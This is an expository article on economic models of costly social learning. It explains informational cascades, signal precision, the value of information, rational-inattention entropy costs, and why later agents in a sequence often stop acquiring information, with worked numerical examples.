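# Choosing How Much to Learn Before Following Others: Signal Precision and Public Belief in Social Learning

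## The sequential model and the value of a signal

In economics, social learning means forming a belief by watching what other people do. For example, a diner might pick the fuller of two restaurants, or a farmer might plant the seed that the neighbours planted last year. This is sensible because earlier choices reflect some of what the people who made them knew. Most of the formal theory dates from 1992 or later. Two papers published that year reached much the same result, that a long line of rational people, each with some information of her own and able to see the choices made before hers, can settle on the wrong choice and stay there.

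Both papers assume that people get their private information for free. Most information takes money or time to acquire, and a person who can see what others chose may reasonably decide not to acquire any of her own. The theory of costly social learning studies how much information people acquire when they can also learn from others' choices, and whether the group ends up knowing the truth. A choice based on no new information teaches the next person nothing, so small savings on information early in the line can leave everyone further back ignorant.

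### Free signals

The standard model has an unknown fact, the *state*, which is H or L with equal probability. Adopting (a product, a treatment, a crop) is the right action in state H, and rejecting is the right action in state L. Agents act one at a time in a fixed order, once each, and an agent earns 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Before acting, she sees what everyone ahead of her chose, but not how those choices turned out. She also has a private signal, a piece of evidence about the state that nobody else sees. Given the state, the signals are independent.

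The *public belief* is the probability of H given only the observed history of actions. It is often easier to work with its *log odds*, log(p/(1 − p)) for a public belief p, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. For example, a signal with two possible results and an accuracy of 0.7 points to the true state 70 percent of the time. One such signal moves the log odds up or down by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and two opposite signals cancel. *Precision* means how informative a signal is. It can be measured by accuracy for a two-valued signal, and is one divided by the variance for a normally distributed signal.

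Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, opens with a story about restaurants that shows what can go wrong. A hundred people must choose between restaurants A and B, and the prior odds are 51 to 49 in favour of A. Ninety-nine of them have a signal that B is better. The one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's signal, sets it against her own, finds that the two cancel and falls back on the prior, which favours A by a hair. She would have gone to A whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing from her and is in exactly the same position. All hundred eat at A. (Banerjee's formal model is a little different: the options lie along a line, only one of them pays, and some people have no signal at all.)

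The two-state version comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Suppose each signal has an accuracy of 0.7. The first agent follows her signal, so her action reveals it to everyone. If she adopts, the public log odds are 0.85. The second agent also adopts if her signal points to H. If it points to L, the two signals cancel and she is indifferent. Suppose that an indifferent agent follows her own signal, so the second action reveals a signal too. If the second agent also adopts, the public log odds rise to 1.69. The third agent's signal can shift them by only 0.85, so she adopts whatever her signal is. The fourth agent knows this, so she learns nothing from the third agent's action and also adopts whatever her own signal is.

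This is a *cascade*, in which actions no longer depend on private information, so the public belief stops changing. If the first two agents choose different actions, the log odds return to zero and the third agent is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one action has been chosen two more times than the other.

We can find how often the cascade is correct by taking the agents in pairs. Both signals in a pair are correct with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. With the remaining probability of 0.42, the signals differ and the process starts again. The cascade is therefore correct with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The public belief in an adoption cascade is also about 0.845, so the agents know exactly how likely they are to be wrong but have no reason to act differently. On average the cascade starts after about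 three and a half agents, and the probability that none has started after ten agents is 1.3 percent.

An accuracy of 0.845 is better than the 0.7 that an agent could manage alone, but it reflects poor use of the group's information. If the signals themselves were visible, the majority of a hundred would be correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. The 0.845 figure also depends on indifferent agents following their own signals, a rule that Banerjee assumed and that the later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, also adopts. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues instead had indifferent agents toss a coin, which makes the second action a less reliable guide to the second signal and lowers the accuracy to about 0.753.

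A *herd* is a run of agents who all take the same action. In this model a cascade always produces a herd, but a herd can also form when every agent in it would have taken a different action after a strong enough signal. *Complete learning* means that the public belief converges to the truth with probability one. Learning is incomplete in the benchmark because the public belief stops changing once it reaches 0.845 or 0.155.

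A cascade is easy to break because the public belief stops changing so early. After a thousand adoptions the public log odds are still 1.69. Publishing one more signal of accuracy 0.7 that points to L lowers them to 0.85, and agents go back to using their own signals. But publishing a signal at the wrong moment can do harm. A public signal of accuracy 0.71, released before anyone has moved, outweighs any single private signal of accuracy 0.7, so everybody follows it from the start and the group is right 71 percent of the time in the long run instead of 84.5 percent.

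### Bounded and unbounded signals

The cascade depends on a limit to how strong a private signal can be. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, call signals *bounded* if the belief an agent would form from her signal alone always stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and *unbounded* if that belief can come arbitrarily close to both. With two states, two actions and free signals, learning is complete if and only if signals are unbounded.

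Whether a signal is bounded depends on how strongly its results can favor one state over the other, not on the range of values it can take. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives two signals that both lie between 0 and 1. In the first, the density of a result s is 1/2 + s in state H and 3/2 − s in state L. The ratio of the two stays between 1/3 and 3, so even the most extreme result moves an agent's belief from 0.5 only to 0.25 or 0.75. In the second, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, so their ratio is s/(1 − s) and results near 0 or 1 are nearly conclusive. Normally distributed signals are also unbounded, since a result far enough out in the tail can overturn any public belief short of certainty.

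The argument for unbounded signals is by contradiction. A Bayesian observer's belief must converge, by the martingale convergence theorem. Suppose it converged to 0.9. Each new agent would then have a steady chance of defying the crowd, and that chance would be larger in state L than in state H. The observer would therefore keep receiving informative observations indefinitely and become certain, which contradicts a belief that stays at 0.9. With bounded signals the argument fails, because beyond some point no signal is strong enough to make an agent defy the crowd. The public belief may reach that point and stop, or it may approach it forever without reaching it, which economists call a *limit cascade*. In practice, both produce a herd that may be wrong.

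Complete learning can still be very slow. As the crowd becomes more reliable, dissent becomes rarer, and one more person following the crowd adds little information. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, reports a result of Christophe Chamley's that, with two actions and unbounded signals, the public belief approaches the truth no faster than 1/t after t agents, whereas it would converge exponentially fast if signals were visible. The distinction between bounded and unbounded signals is also somewhat artificial. According to the 2021 survey, no data could distinguish a world in which overwhelming signals are extremely rare from one in which they never occur, so a modeller may choose whichever assumption is convenient. That seems fair when signals are free, but it is much less clear that the choice matters in the same way when agents must pay for them, because an agent pays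 before she knows whether her signal will be one of the rare strong ones.

### Paying for a signal

When agents can buy information, each agent looks at the history, chooses an *experiment*, pays for it, sees the result and then acts. An experiment is any source of information, described by how likely each result is in each state. An agent can always choose to buy nothing. Later agents see her action but not her result.

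What would she pay? The *value of information* is the rise in her expected payoff from acting after seeing a signal, before its cost is deducted. Write q for the public belief. With no signal she takes the likelier action and is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). With a signal of accuracy 0.7 she can follow it and be right 70 percent of the time, or ignore it and do as well as before. The signal is therefore worth 0.7 − max(q, 1 − q) if that is positive, and otherwise nothing. The same sum works for any accuracy:

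| Public belief in H | Chance of being right with no signal | Value of a signal of accuracy 0.7 | Value of a signal of accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The zero values matter most. A signal has value only if some result of it would change what the agent does. At a public belief of 0.8, the odds on H are 4 to 1. A bad result from the weaker signal cuts them to about 1.7 to 1, and a good result raises them. Either result changes the agent's belief, but she adopts in both cases, so her payoff stays the same. A bad result from the stronger signal cuts the odds to 4 to 9, and she rejects.

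The *investment region* is the set of public beliefs at which the value of some available experiment exceeds its cost, so the agent buys. For the signal of accuracy 0.7 at a price c, it runs from 0.3 + c to 0.7 − c. At a price of zero, the region is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, the same range in which private signals affect actions in Vives's account of the free-signal model. Outside that range, the free-signal agent is in a cascade. A positive price narrows the region from both sides. At a price of 0.05, agents buy between 0.35 and 0.65, and at any price above 0.2 they never buy.

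Some prices limit learning however good the experiments are. Even a perfect experiment can only raise an agent's chance of being right from max(q, 1 − q) to 1. If every experiment carries an *entry fee*, a fixed cost for any signal however imprecise, then nobody buys once the public belief q is less than the fee away from 0 or 1. With a fee of 0.05, purchases stop at the latest when q passes 0.95 or falls below 0.05. This is true even when signals are unbounded, because a result that would overturn the crowd is possible but too rare to justify the fee.

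Without an entry fee, agents can buy very weak signals at very low cost, and whether these are worth buying depends heavily on the public belief. If the belief favors one action, a weak signal would change the decision only after a very unlikely result, and *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) finds that the gain then does not cover the cost. If the belief leaves the agent exactly indifferent, even a slightly informative result decides the action. The value of a weak signal is then proportional to the square root of its precision, so a signal with a hundredth of the precision has a tenth of the value. If cost is proportional to precision, a sufficiently weak signal is therefore worth more than it costs at that belief.

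### What the buyer leaves out

An agent who weighs the value of a signal against its cost counts only her own payoff. Her action also informs everyone who acts after her, but she gains nothing from that. Banerjee named this problem the "herd externality" in a setting where signals are free and the loss comes from agents ignoring evidence they already have. Bikhchandani and colleagues add in their 2021 survey that costly signals cause a further loss, because agents also decline to gather evidence that would have been useful to others.

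A signal can be worth much more to later agents than to the agent who receives it. In the benchmark, suppose the first agent has adopted, so the public belief is 0.7. According to the table, the second agent's signal is then worth nothing to her, because she is right 70 percent of the time whether she follows it or copies. She is indifferent between the two, but the group's whole advantage over a single person depends on what agents in her position choose. The line ends up right 84.5 percent of the time if they follow their signals and 70 percent if they all copy.

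This is why hiding early choices can make the group better off. Banerjee shows that people who do not yet know their place in the line may all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first eleven agents in the benchmark act in isolation, the majority of their actions is right about 92 percent of the time, and everyone after them can use that majority as a guide. The survey calls such early agents "sacrificial lambs", though the first two give up nothing, since they would have been right 70 percent of the time anyway.

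David Blackwell proved in 1953 that a more informative source never lowers the expected payoff of a person deciding alone, whatever the decision. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2025) shows that this result fails when people decide in sequence. With better signals, early agents may act in ways that reveal less, which can leave someone later in the sequence worse off. For one source to be at least as good as another for every agent in every decision problem, the first must be unbounded. In the benchmark model, which has two-valued signals and two actions, better signals do help (barring knife-edge payoffs), because an action reveals either the whole signal or none of it. Raising the accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 makes the cascade right 94 percent of the time.

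### Two states or a number

So far the state has had two values, and an agent's demand for information has depended on which value the history favours and how strongly. At a public belief of 0.8, only evidence against H could change her mind, and at 0.2, only evidence for it could. Demand can also fall and then recover. After one adoption, the public belief is 0.7 and a signal of accuracy 0.7 is worthless. If a rejection follows, the belief returns to one half and the same signal is worth 0.2.

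Other models behave differently. In Vives's model, the state is a normally distributed number, and an agent's loss is the square of her error in predicting it. The value of a signal there depends on *public precision*, which is one divided by the variance of the public belief. If public precision is τ, a signal of precision s cuts the expected loss from 1/τ to 1/(τ + s). With s equal to 1, that saves 0.5 when τ is 1 and about 0.009 when τ is 10. The saving does not depend on the public estimate, so it is the same whether the history points to a high number or a low one.

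The value of a signal never reaches zero, because every change in belief changes the best prediction. The economist Nageeb Ali calls this kind of decision problem *responsive*. Only the cost of a signal can stop an agent from buying one. Public precision never falls, and as it builds up, each generation buys less precise signals. One could calculate this path before anyone makes a prediction, whereas with two states, what people buy depends on how the early signals happen to turn out.

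## Binary signals and entropy costs: only the first agent pays

In the two simplest models with two states and a price on information, only the first agent buys any, and everyone after her copies her action. The agents are identical, start from an even prior, and see every earlier action. The price depends on the signal's accuracy in one model and on how much uncertainty the signal removes in the other.

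### Paying for accuracy

Suppose each agent can buy one symmetric binary signal, which has two possible results and points to the true state with the same probability q in both states. The agent chooses the accuracy q and pays K(q). An accuracy of 0.5 is a coin toss and costs nothing. K is convex, so each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. Here p denotes the public belief in H.

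An agent who follows her signal is right with probability q whatever the public belief is, because the signal is equally reliable in both states. So whenever she buys a signal, she chooses the same accuracy q*, where a little more accuracy would cost as much as it earns, K′(q*) = 1. The public belief p affects only whether she buys. Buying gives her q* − K(q*) on average, and copying the crowd gives her the larger of p and 1 − p. She buys if the first payoff is larger.

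If K(q) = 2.5(q − 0.5)², its slope is 5(q − 0.5), which equals 1 at q = 0.7. A signal of that accuracy costs 0.1, so buying it gives a net payoff of 0.6, and the investment region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The first agent starts with a belief of 0.5 and buys the signal. The public belief rises to 0.7 if she adopts and falls to 0.3 if she rejects. Both beliefs are outside the investment region, so the second agent copies her and a cascade begins.

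The result hardly depends on the exact cost function. From an even prior, the first action moves the public belief to q* or 1 − q*, so the second agent can be right with probability q* without buying a signal. Buying one would give her q* − K(q*), which is less as long as the signal costs something, so she doesn't buy one.

The group is then right 70 percent of the time forever, compared with 84.5 percent when signals of the same accuracy are free. Even a price of a penny deters the second agent as surely as a price of 0.1, because a second signal of accuracy 0.7 is worth nothing after one adoption. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) studied a small fee of this sort in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*. Theory predicts a single purchase, but their subjects bought more.

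The loss is large compared with the cost of avoiding it. In the worked example, a perfect signal costs 0.625. Even with only three agents, their total payoff after costs would rise from 2.0 to 2.375 if the first agent bought it. She does not buy it because her own payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.375.

Bikhchandani and colleagues use the term *fashion leader* for an agent whose signal others know to be more accurate than their own. In the free-signal model, a first agent with even a slight advantage starts a cascade as soon as she acts. When signals cost money, the first agent becomes a fashion leader even if she starts with no advantage, because the agents after her choose not to buy a signal.

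### A second purchase from an uneven prior

The argument changes a little if the prior already favours one state, say H. If the first agent's signal also points to H, the public belief moves further from one half and later agents buy no signals. If her signal points to L, it partly cancels the prior, and the belief may return to the investment region.

Whether this can happen depends on how wide the region is compared with the step that one signal causes. A signal of accuracy q* multiplies or divides the odds on H by q*/(1 − q*). Write v for q* − K(q*), the value of buying. The region then runs from odds of (1 − v)/v to odds of v/(1 − v), so a step can start and end inside it only if

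q*/(1 − q*) < (v/(1 − v))².

For an accuracy of 0.7, this requires a cost below about 0.096. The worked example's cost of 0.1 is slightly too high. From a prior slightly below 0.6, a rejection takes the public belief to about 0.39, just below the region's lower end of 0.4.

Now suppose K(q) = 31.25(q − 0.5)⁴. The best accuracy is still 0.7, but it costs only 0.05, and agents buy signals when the public belief is between 0.35 and 0.65. Starting from a prior of 0.6, the belief rises to 0.78 if the first agent adopts, and buying ends. If she rejects, it falls to 0.39 and the second agent also buys a signal. If the second agent rejects too, the belief falls to 0.22 and buying ends. If she adopts, the belief returns to 0.6 and the third agent faces the same problem as the first. On average, about 1.85 agents buy a signal, and the group ends up right 78 percent of the time instead of 70 percent.

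Making information cheaper at every level of accuracy does not necessarily have this effect. With a quadratic cost k(q − 0.5)², the condition fails however small k is. A lower k widens the region, but it also leads the agent to choose a more accurate signal, which increases the step by more than the region widens. A second purchase requires a signal that is cheap for its accuracy, with costs rising so steeply beyond it that agents do not want a more accurate one.

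### Paying to reduce uncertainty

Restricting agents to symmetric signals matters because someone who is already 80 percent sure of H might prefer a test that is good at detecting H and gives few false alarms. The theory of *rational inattention*, introduced by the economist Christopher Sims, lets the agent choose any experiment and bases its cost on how much uncertainty it removes.

The theory usually measures uncertainty by *Shannon entropy*. For a belief p in one of two states, this is

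h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and reaches its maximum of about 0.693 at p = 0.5. An experiment costs the average reduction in entropy it produces times a unit price λ. With λ = 0.5, learning the state for certain costs someone with an even prior about 0.347. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, motivate the formula with a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each. The entropy cost is proportional to the number of questions she expects to need.

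The agent can choose any experiment, but her problem reduces to choosing two numbers. Matějka and McKay show that she never chooses an experiment in which two different results lead to the same action, because merging them would lower her information cost without changing what she does. With two actions, she therefore needs at most two results, one after which she adopts and one after which she rejects. All that matters about each result is her *posterior*, her belief after seeing it. The two posteriors must average out to p, because Bayesian beliefs do not drift in a predictable direction.

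Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, find the best pair of posteriors graphically. Let Δ be the gain from choosing the right action over the wrong one. The score of a posterior r is the expected payoff from acting at r, plus λh(r). The agent's overall payoff is the average score of her two posteriors minus λh(p), which she cannot change.

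Plotted against r, the score has two humps, one on each side of r = 0.5, with a dip between them. If the agent picks one posterior on each hump, her average score is the height, at p, of the straight line that joins the two points. The highest such line rests on the tops of both humps. On the right-hand hump the score is Δr + λh(r), and its slope is Δ − λ ln(r/(1 − r)). The slope is zero where

ln(r/(1 − r)) = Δ/λ, or r* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/λ)).

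The top of the left-hand hump is the mirror image, 1 − r*.

The same line passes above every p between the two tops, so an agent who starts at any of these beliefs aims for the same two posteriors. Caplin and Dean call this property *locally invariant posteriors*. Beyond the tops, no line between two points on the curve rises above it, so the agent does best to acquire no information. The two posteriors are therefore the edges of the investment region, the set of public beliefs whose log odds lie between −Δ/λ and Δ/λ. Ghosh (2020) states the same condition in *Too Costly To Follow Blindly* for people learning about their own types.

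With Δ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the edges are at log odds of 2 and −2, which are beliefs of about 0.881 and 0.119. The next table shows what an agent buys at different public beliefs:

| Public belief in H | Chance that she adopts | Cost of what she learns | Net gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.164 | 0.217 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.123 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.068 | 0.013 |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
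| 0.881 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In every row she is right with probability 0.881 when she acts, but the amount she has to learn to reach that probability shrinks steadily to zero at the edge. By contrast, the agent whose cost depends on accuracy chooses the same signal throughout her region and then abruptly stops learning.

The experiment also becomes lopsided. Matějka and McKay's formula gives the chance of adopting in state H as Pe^(Δ/λ)/(Pe^(Δ/λ) + 1 − P), where P is the overall chance of adopting. In state L, the term e^(Δ/λ) multiplies 1 − P instead. At a public belief of 0.8, the agent adopts 98 percent of the time in state H but rejects only 47 percent of the time in state L. She is still as likely to be right when she rejects as when she adopts.

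### Why the second agent buys nothing

The first agent starts with a belief of 0.5, pays 0.164 and ends with a belief of 0.881 or 0.119. Her action reveals which belief she reached, so the public belief moves exactly to an edge of the investment region. The second agent therefore starts with one of the two beliefs she would have paid to reach.

This is because the first agent stopped learning at the point where a little more information was not worth its cost. The second agent starts from the belief where the first stopped and has the same payoffs and information costs, so a little more is not worth it to her either.

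Unlike the result for symmetric signals, this one holds from every prior inside the region, whether or not the prior is even. Under entropy costs, two agents who learn one after the other pay the same total as one agent who reaches the same final beliefs alone, so the first agent has no reason to stop partway. When agents pay K(q), each can buy only one signal and the price starts again from zero for the next agent, which is why a second purchase was possible in that case.

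The distinction between bounded and unbounded signals determines whether learning is complete when signals are free, but it doesn't matter here. Agents can choose any experiment, including one that sometimes gives nearly conclusive evidence, and still only the first agent acquires information. Only the ratio of Δ to λ affects how much the group knows. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the group is right 98.2 percent of the time. At 0.1, it is wrong about once in 22,000 times. A low enough λ makes the herd very reliable, but at any positive λ it can still be wrong, and later agents won't correct it.

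At λ = 0.5, the benefit to the second agent alone would also be enough to justify the first agent learning more. Certainty would cost the first agent about 0.183 more than the signal she chooses and raise her chance of being right by only 0.119, so she doesn't choose it. But it would also raise the second agent's chance by 0.119, and their joint gain of 0.238 would exceed the extra cost.

### How much depends on entropy

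Caplin and Dean tested the formula for r* on people deciding alone. Subjects saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and judged which of two equally likely numbers of balls were red. The numbers were 47 and 53 in the easier version and 49 and 51 in the harder one. The prize for a right answer ranged from $2 to $30. If the formula holds and people value money in proportion to its amount, the prize divided by the log odds of being right equals λ, so it should be the same at every prize.

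The estimate of λ tended to rise with the prize in both versions. People became more accurate when more was at stake, but by less than the formula predicts. Risk aversion explains some of the gap. Of the 50 subjects Caplin and Dean examined individually, 17 had a significantly higher λ at $30 than at $2, and 13 still did after adjusting for each person's attitude to risk.

This is evidence against the exact position of the edges, but the result that only the first agent buys information does not depend on that position. Caplin and Dean show that posteriors stay fixed in the same way if another concave measure of uncertainty replaces entropy. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, make this property an axiom and note that costs of this kind cover many forms of sequential learning. For example, a person might watch a noisy process, at a constant cost per minute,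 until her belief reaches an upper or a lower threshold. The next person starts at that threshold and has no reason to begin watching.

The order of events matters more. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, consider someone who must decide how much attention to pay before she sees another person's guess. They prove that, apart from one knife-edge case, she either buys a symmetric binary signal of one fixed accuracy and follows it regardless of the guess, or pays nothing and copies the guess. This is the rule from the model with K(q), although here the agent may choose any experiment. A lopsided one is of no use to her, because she does not yet know which way the guess will point. (Their own subjects often paid attention and then deferred to the other person anyway.)

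With Δ = 1 and λ = 0.5, a second agent who chooses her precision before seeing the first agent's guess acquires no information once the first agent's accuracy exceeds 0.717. If she sees the guess before choosing, she continues to acquire information until that accuracy reaches 0.881. The first agent, acting alone, has an accuracy of 0.881, so the second agent acquires nothing under either order. If the first agent were right only 80 percent of the time, the second would acquire information only if she saw the guess before choosing.

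A more serious limitation of the entropy cost is that the price of an experiment depends on what the buyer already believes. At λ = 0.5, a test with accuracy 0.7 costs 0.041 when the public belief is 0.5 and 0.027 when it is 0.8. But a laboratory charges the same for a blood test whatever the doctor expects it to show. The entropy cost seems to suit attention and thought better than information sold at a posted price, for which K(q) is more natural.

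The result that only the first agent buys information also depends on information having a cost. Matějka and McKay mention a version by Sims in which a person can process up to a fixed amount of information for free, and no more. A second agent would then have no reason to leave her capacity unused. Even at a belief of 0.881, she could use it to look for rare but strong evidence against the crowd, and learning would continue.

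### When people want different things

All of this assumes that the same action is right for everyone. Caplin, Leahy and Matějka (2015), in *Social Learning and Selective Attention*, study a market where buyers have different tastes and a new buyer does not know which product suits hers. In each period a large group of buyers arrives. They see the market shares from all earlier periods, incur an entropy cost to learn about their own tastes, choose once and leave. Market shares can reveal how common each taste is, but not which taste a particular buyer has, so later generations may still find it worthwhile to learn about their own.

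Suppose there are two products, A and B, with Δ = 1 and λ = 0.5 as before, and 70 percent of buyers would prefer A. If the first generation buys some of each, everyone who arrives later can infer the 70 percent exactly from the market shares, and so starts with a belief of 0.7 that A is right for her. By the table above, A's long-run market share is then 76 percent. This is higher than the share of buyers who prefer A because buyers lean towards the product that suits most people. Those who prefer A choose it 96 percent of the time, while those who prefer B choose B only 70 percent of the time.

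The market can also get stuck on A. If the first buyers expect more than 88.1 percent of people to prefer A, they all choose it without looking into it. A's market share is then 100 percent whatever people's tastes are, so the next generation learns nothing from it and does the same. This continues even if half of all buyers would be happier with B.

Caplin and colleagues prove that, with more products and more tastes, market shares settle after a finite number of periods. Buyers then choose among the products that still sell as if they knew exactly how common each taste is. The only remaining inefficiency is that a good product may have no buyers.

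This can affect most of the market. In one of their examples, each taste has its own ideal product, and the five most common tastes belong to 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 percent of buyers. The cost of learning is fairly high relative to the gain. The four leading products take about 47, 32, 18 and 3 percent of sales, and the fifth has no sales. Buyers with the most common taste find their ideal product 64 percent of the time, and those with the fourth most common taste find theirs 6 percent of the time. The 66 percent of buyers with other tastes never find theirs, and would do better to choose at random.

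Caplin and colleagues suggest taxing the early favourites and subsidising the rest, so that the first generation tries every product. Its choices would reveal how common each taste is, and the government could then remove the taxes. The first buyers would make worse choices and put in more effort. The scheme works in the example, but if there are fewer products than tastes, one round of trials may not reveal enough, and they leave open which policy is best in that case.

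### When agents differ or actions are hard to see

Suppose again that everyone wants the same thing, but learning is easier for some than for others. If the first agent has a λ of 0.5 and the second has a λ of 0.25, the second agent's learning region extends to 0.982. She finds the public belief at 0.881 and learns at a cost of about 0.069, which moves the belief to 0.982 or 0.018. An agent with more at stake would do the same, because only the ratio Δ/λ matters.

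It would be better still if she went first. The group would be right 98.2 percent of the time from the start, and the two agents' total learning cost would fall from 0.233 to 0.151. With free signals, the usual advice is the opposite. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority so that juniors would not simply defer. That makes sense when juniors already have information that deference would hide. Under entropy costs, a junior who votes first has to acquire information that a senior could have acquired at lower cost.

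Copying also requires that people can see what others did. Suppose that one action in ten enters the public record wrongly. After a recorded adoption by the first agent, the public belief is about 0.805 instead of 0.881, so it lies inside the investment region. The second agent spends about 0.064 and ends up at 0.881 or 0.119. Her action enters the same unreliable record, so the third agent also starts inside the region and pays. However long the record grows, the public belief is a weighted average of 0.881 and 0.119, so it never reaches either edge of the region. Every agent therefore buys some information, but each is still right only 88.1 percent of the time, because purchases after the first only make up for errors in the record.

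## Normally distributed signals and two actions: why precision starts with a jump

The buyers in the last section chose either a test with two possible results or any experiment they liked. Much real evidence is less flexible. A clinic that tries a drug on more patients, or a firm that surveys more customers, gets an average whose error is roughly normal and shrinks as the sample grows. The buyer chooses the sample size but not the form of the evidence. If she already leans towards one action, a small sample is worth almost nothing to her, so she buys a fairly large one or none at all.

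### The chance of being right

Let the state be 1 if adopting is right and 0 if rejecting is right. The public belief that the state is 1 is m, and its log odds are L. An agent who buys precision r sees a signal s, normally distributed with mean equal to the state and variance 1/r. Precision is equivalent to sample size, so four independent signals of precision 1 are as informative as one signal of precision 4.

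By Bayes' rule, a result s moves the log odds from L to L + r(s − 1/2). A result of 1/2 is neutral, and results further from it are stronger evidence. The agent adopts if the new log odds are positive, which means that s is above 1/2 − L/r. In state 1 this happens with probability Φ(L/√r + √r/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In state 0 she correctly rejects with probability Φ(√r/2 − L/√r). Her overall chance of being right is therefore

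V(r) = mΦ(L/√r + √r/2) + (1 − m)Φ(√r/2 − L/√r).

For example, if the public belief is 0.8 and the precision is 1, the agent rejects only if her signal is below −0.89. She adopts 97 percent of the time in state 1 and rejects 19 percent of the time in state 0. She is right 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if she copies the crowd, so the signal is worth 0.014.

The value of a signal depends heavily on where the public belief starts:

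| Precision | Gain at a public belief of 0.5 | Gain at a public belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.099 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.341 | 0.088 |

When the belief is 0.5, the first unit of precision is worth far more than the second, and each later unit adds less than the one before. When the belief is 0.8, the second unit is worth about twice as much as the first.

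### The first bit of precision

At an even belief, L is zero and the gain is Φ(√r/2) − 1/2. For small r this is close to 0.2√r, which is the square-root rule for an indifferent agent. A precision of 0.01 therefore gives a gain of about 0.02.

At any other belief, the agent already favors one action, and a signal helps her only if it can change her choice. The signal changes her log odds by r(s − 1/2), which has a standard deviation of √r. When the precision r is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1. At a belief of 0.8, she changes her mind only if the log odds fall by at least 1.39, so the signal would have to be nearly fourteen standard deviations from its average.

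The marginal value of precision makes this exact. A change in r also moves the cutoff between adopting and rejecting. At the cutoff the agent is indifferent, so a slight move there costs her nothing, and the derivative simplifies to

V′(r) = √(m(1 − m)) / (2√(2πr)) × exp(−L²/(2r) − r/8).

The most important factor for small r is exp(−L²/(2r)). Halving r squares this factor, so it shrinks faster than any power of r. At a belief of 0.8 and a precision of 0.01, it has more than forty zeros after the decimal point. When L is zero, the factor is 1 for every r, and the marginal value goes to infinity as r approaches zero.

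The formula also implies that returns to precision start to diminish at r = 2(√(1 + L²) − 1), which is about 1.42 at a public belief of 0.8. The further the public belief is from one half, the more precision the agent must acquire before returns start to diminish.

Returns diminish quickly once precision is high, because the factor exp(−r/8) dominates. In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) prove more generally that, with finitely many states and actions, the value of one more independent signal eventually falls exponentially. Increasing returns therefore occur only at low precision.

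### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the problem in general terms in 1984. They indexed a family of experiments by a number that is zero when the experiment provides no information. Under certain smoothness conditions, the marginal value of information at zero is zero. If enough information has positive value, the marginal value must rise at some point. Economists call this the *nonconcavity of the value of information*.

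Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and signal results, which rules out normal signals. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extend the theorem and separate its condition on the decision from its conditions on the signal. The decision condition requires the best actions after all results to approach a single action as information vanishes. The signal conditions require the probabilities of the results to change smoothly as the index rises from zero.

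Whether a normal signal meets these conditions depends partly on whether the index is √r or r. With √r, the signal's probabilities change smoothly enough. The condition on the decision also holds at a belief of 0.8, because any given result leads to adoption once the signal is weak enough. It fails at a belief of 0.5, where a result above 1/2 leads to adoption and a result below 1/2 leads to rejection, however weak the signal is. With r as the index, the probabilities change too abruptly near zero for the theorem to apply, but the formula for V′(r) shows that the marginal value at 0.8 is still zero.

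Chade and Schlee show that relabelling the quantity of information does not remove the difficulty. If the marginal value of information starts at zero and its marginal cost does not, a small purchase loses money, whichever scale the buyer uses to measure it.

Even a small amount of information can be valuable if the signal is not normally distributed. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, the signal is uniform between 0 and 1 in one state, and between θ and 1 + θ in the other. If θ is small, most results are uninformative, but with probability θ the result falls outside the overlap and reveals the state. At a public belief of 0.8, this signal is worth 0.2θ to an agent with two actions, so its value is proportional to θ even when θ is tiny. A weak normal signal almost always moves the belief only slightly, which doesn't help an agent who needs a large move to change actions.

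*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the value of information is concave, with a positive marginal value at zero, when the quantity of information is measured by the average reduction in entropy, or a similar measure, and the agent gets the experiment that best suits her decision for each quantity. This is why purchases under entropy costs shrank smoothly to nothing at the edge of the investment region. An agent near the edge could buy a small chance of a strong result, an option she does not have when she can buy only normal signals.

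*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) shows that the marginal value is zero for every decision if the average move in beliefs vanishes faster than the quantity of information does. This condition depends only on the signal. With normal signals the average move shrinks only like √r, so the condition fails, and whether the marginal value is zero depends on the decision.

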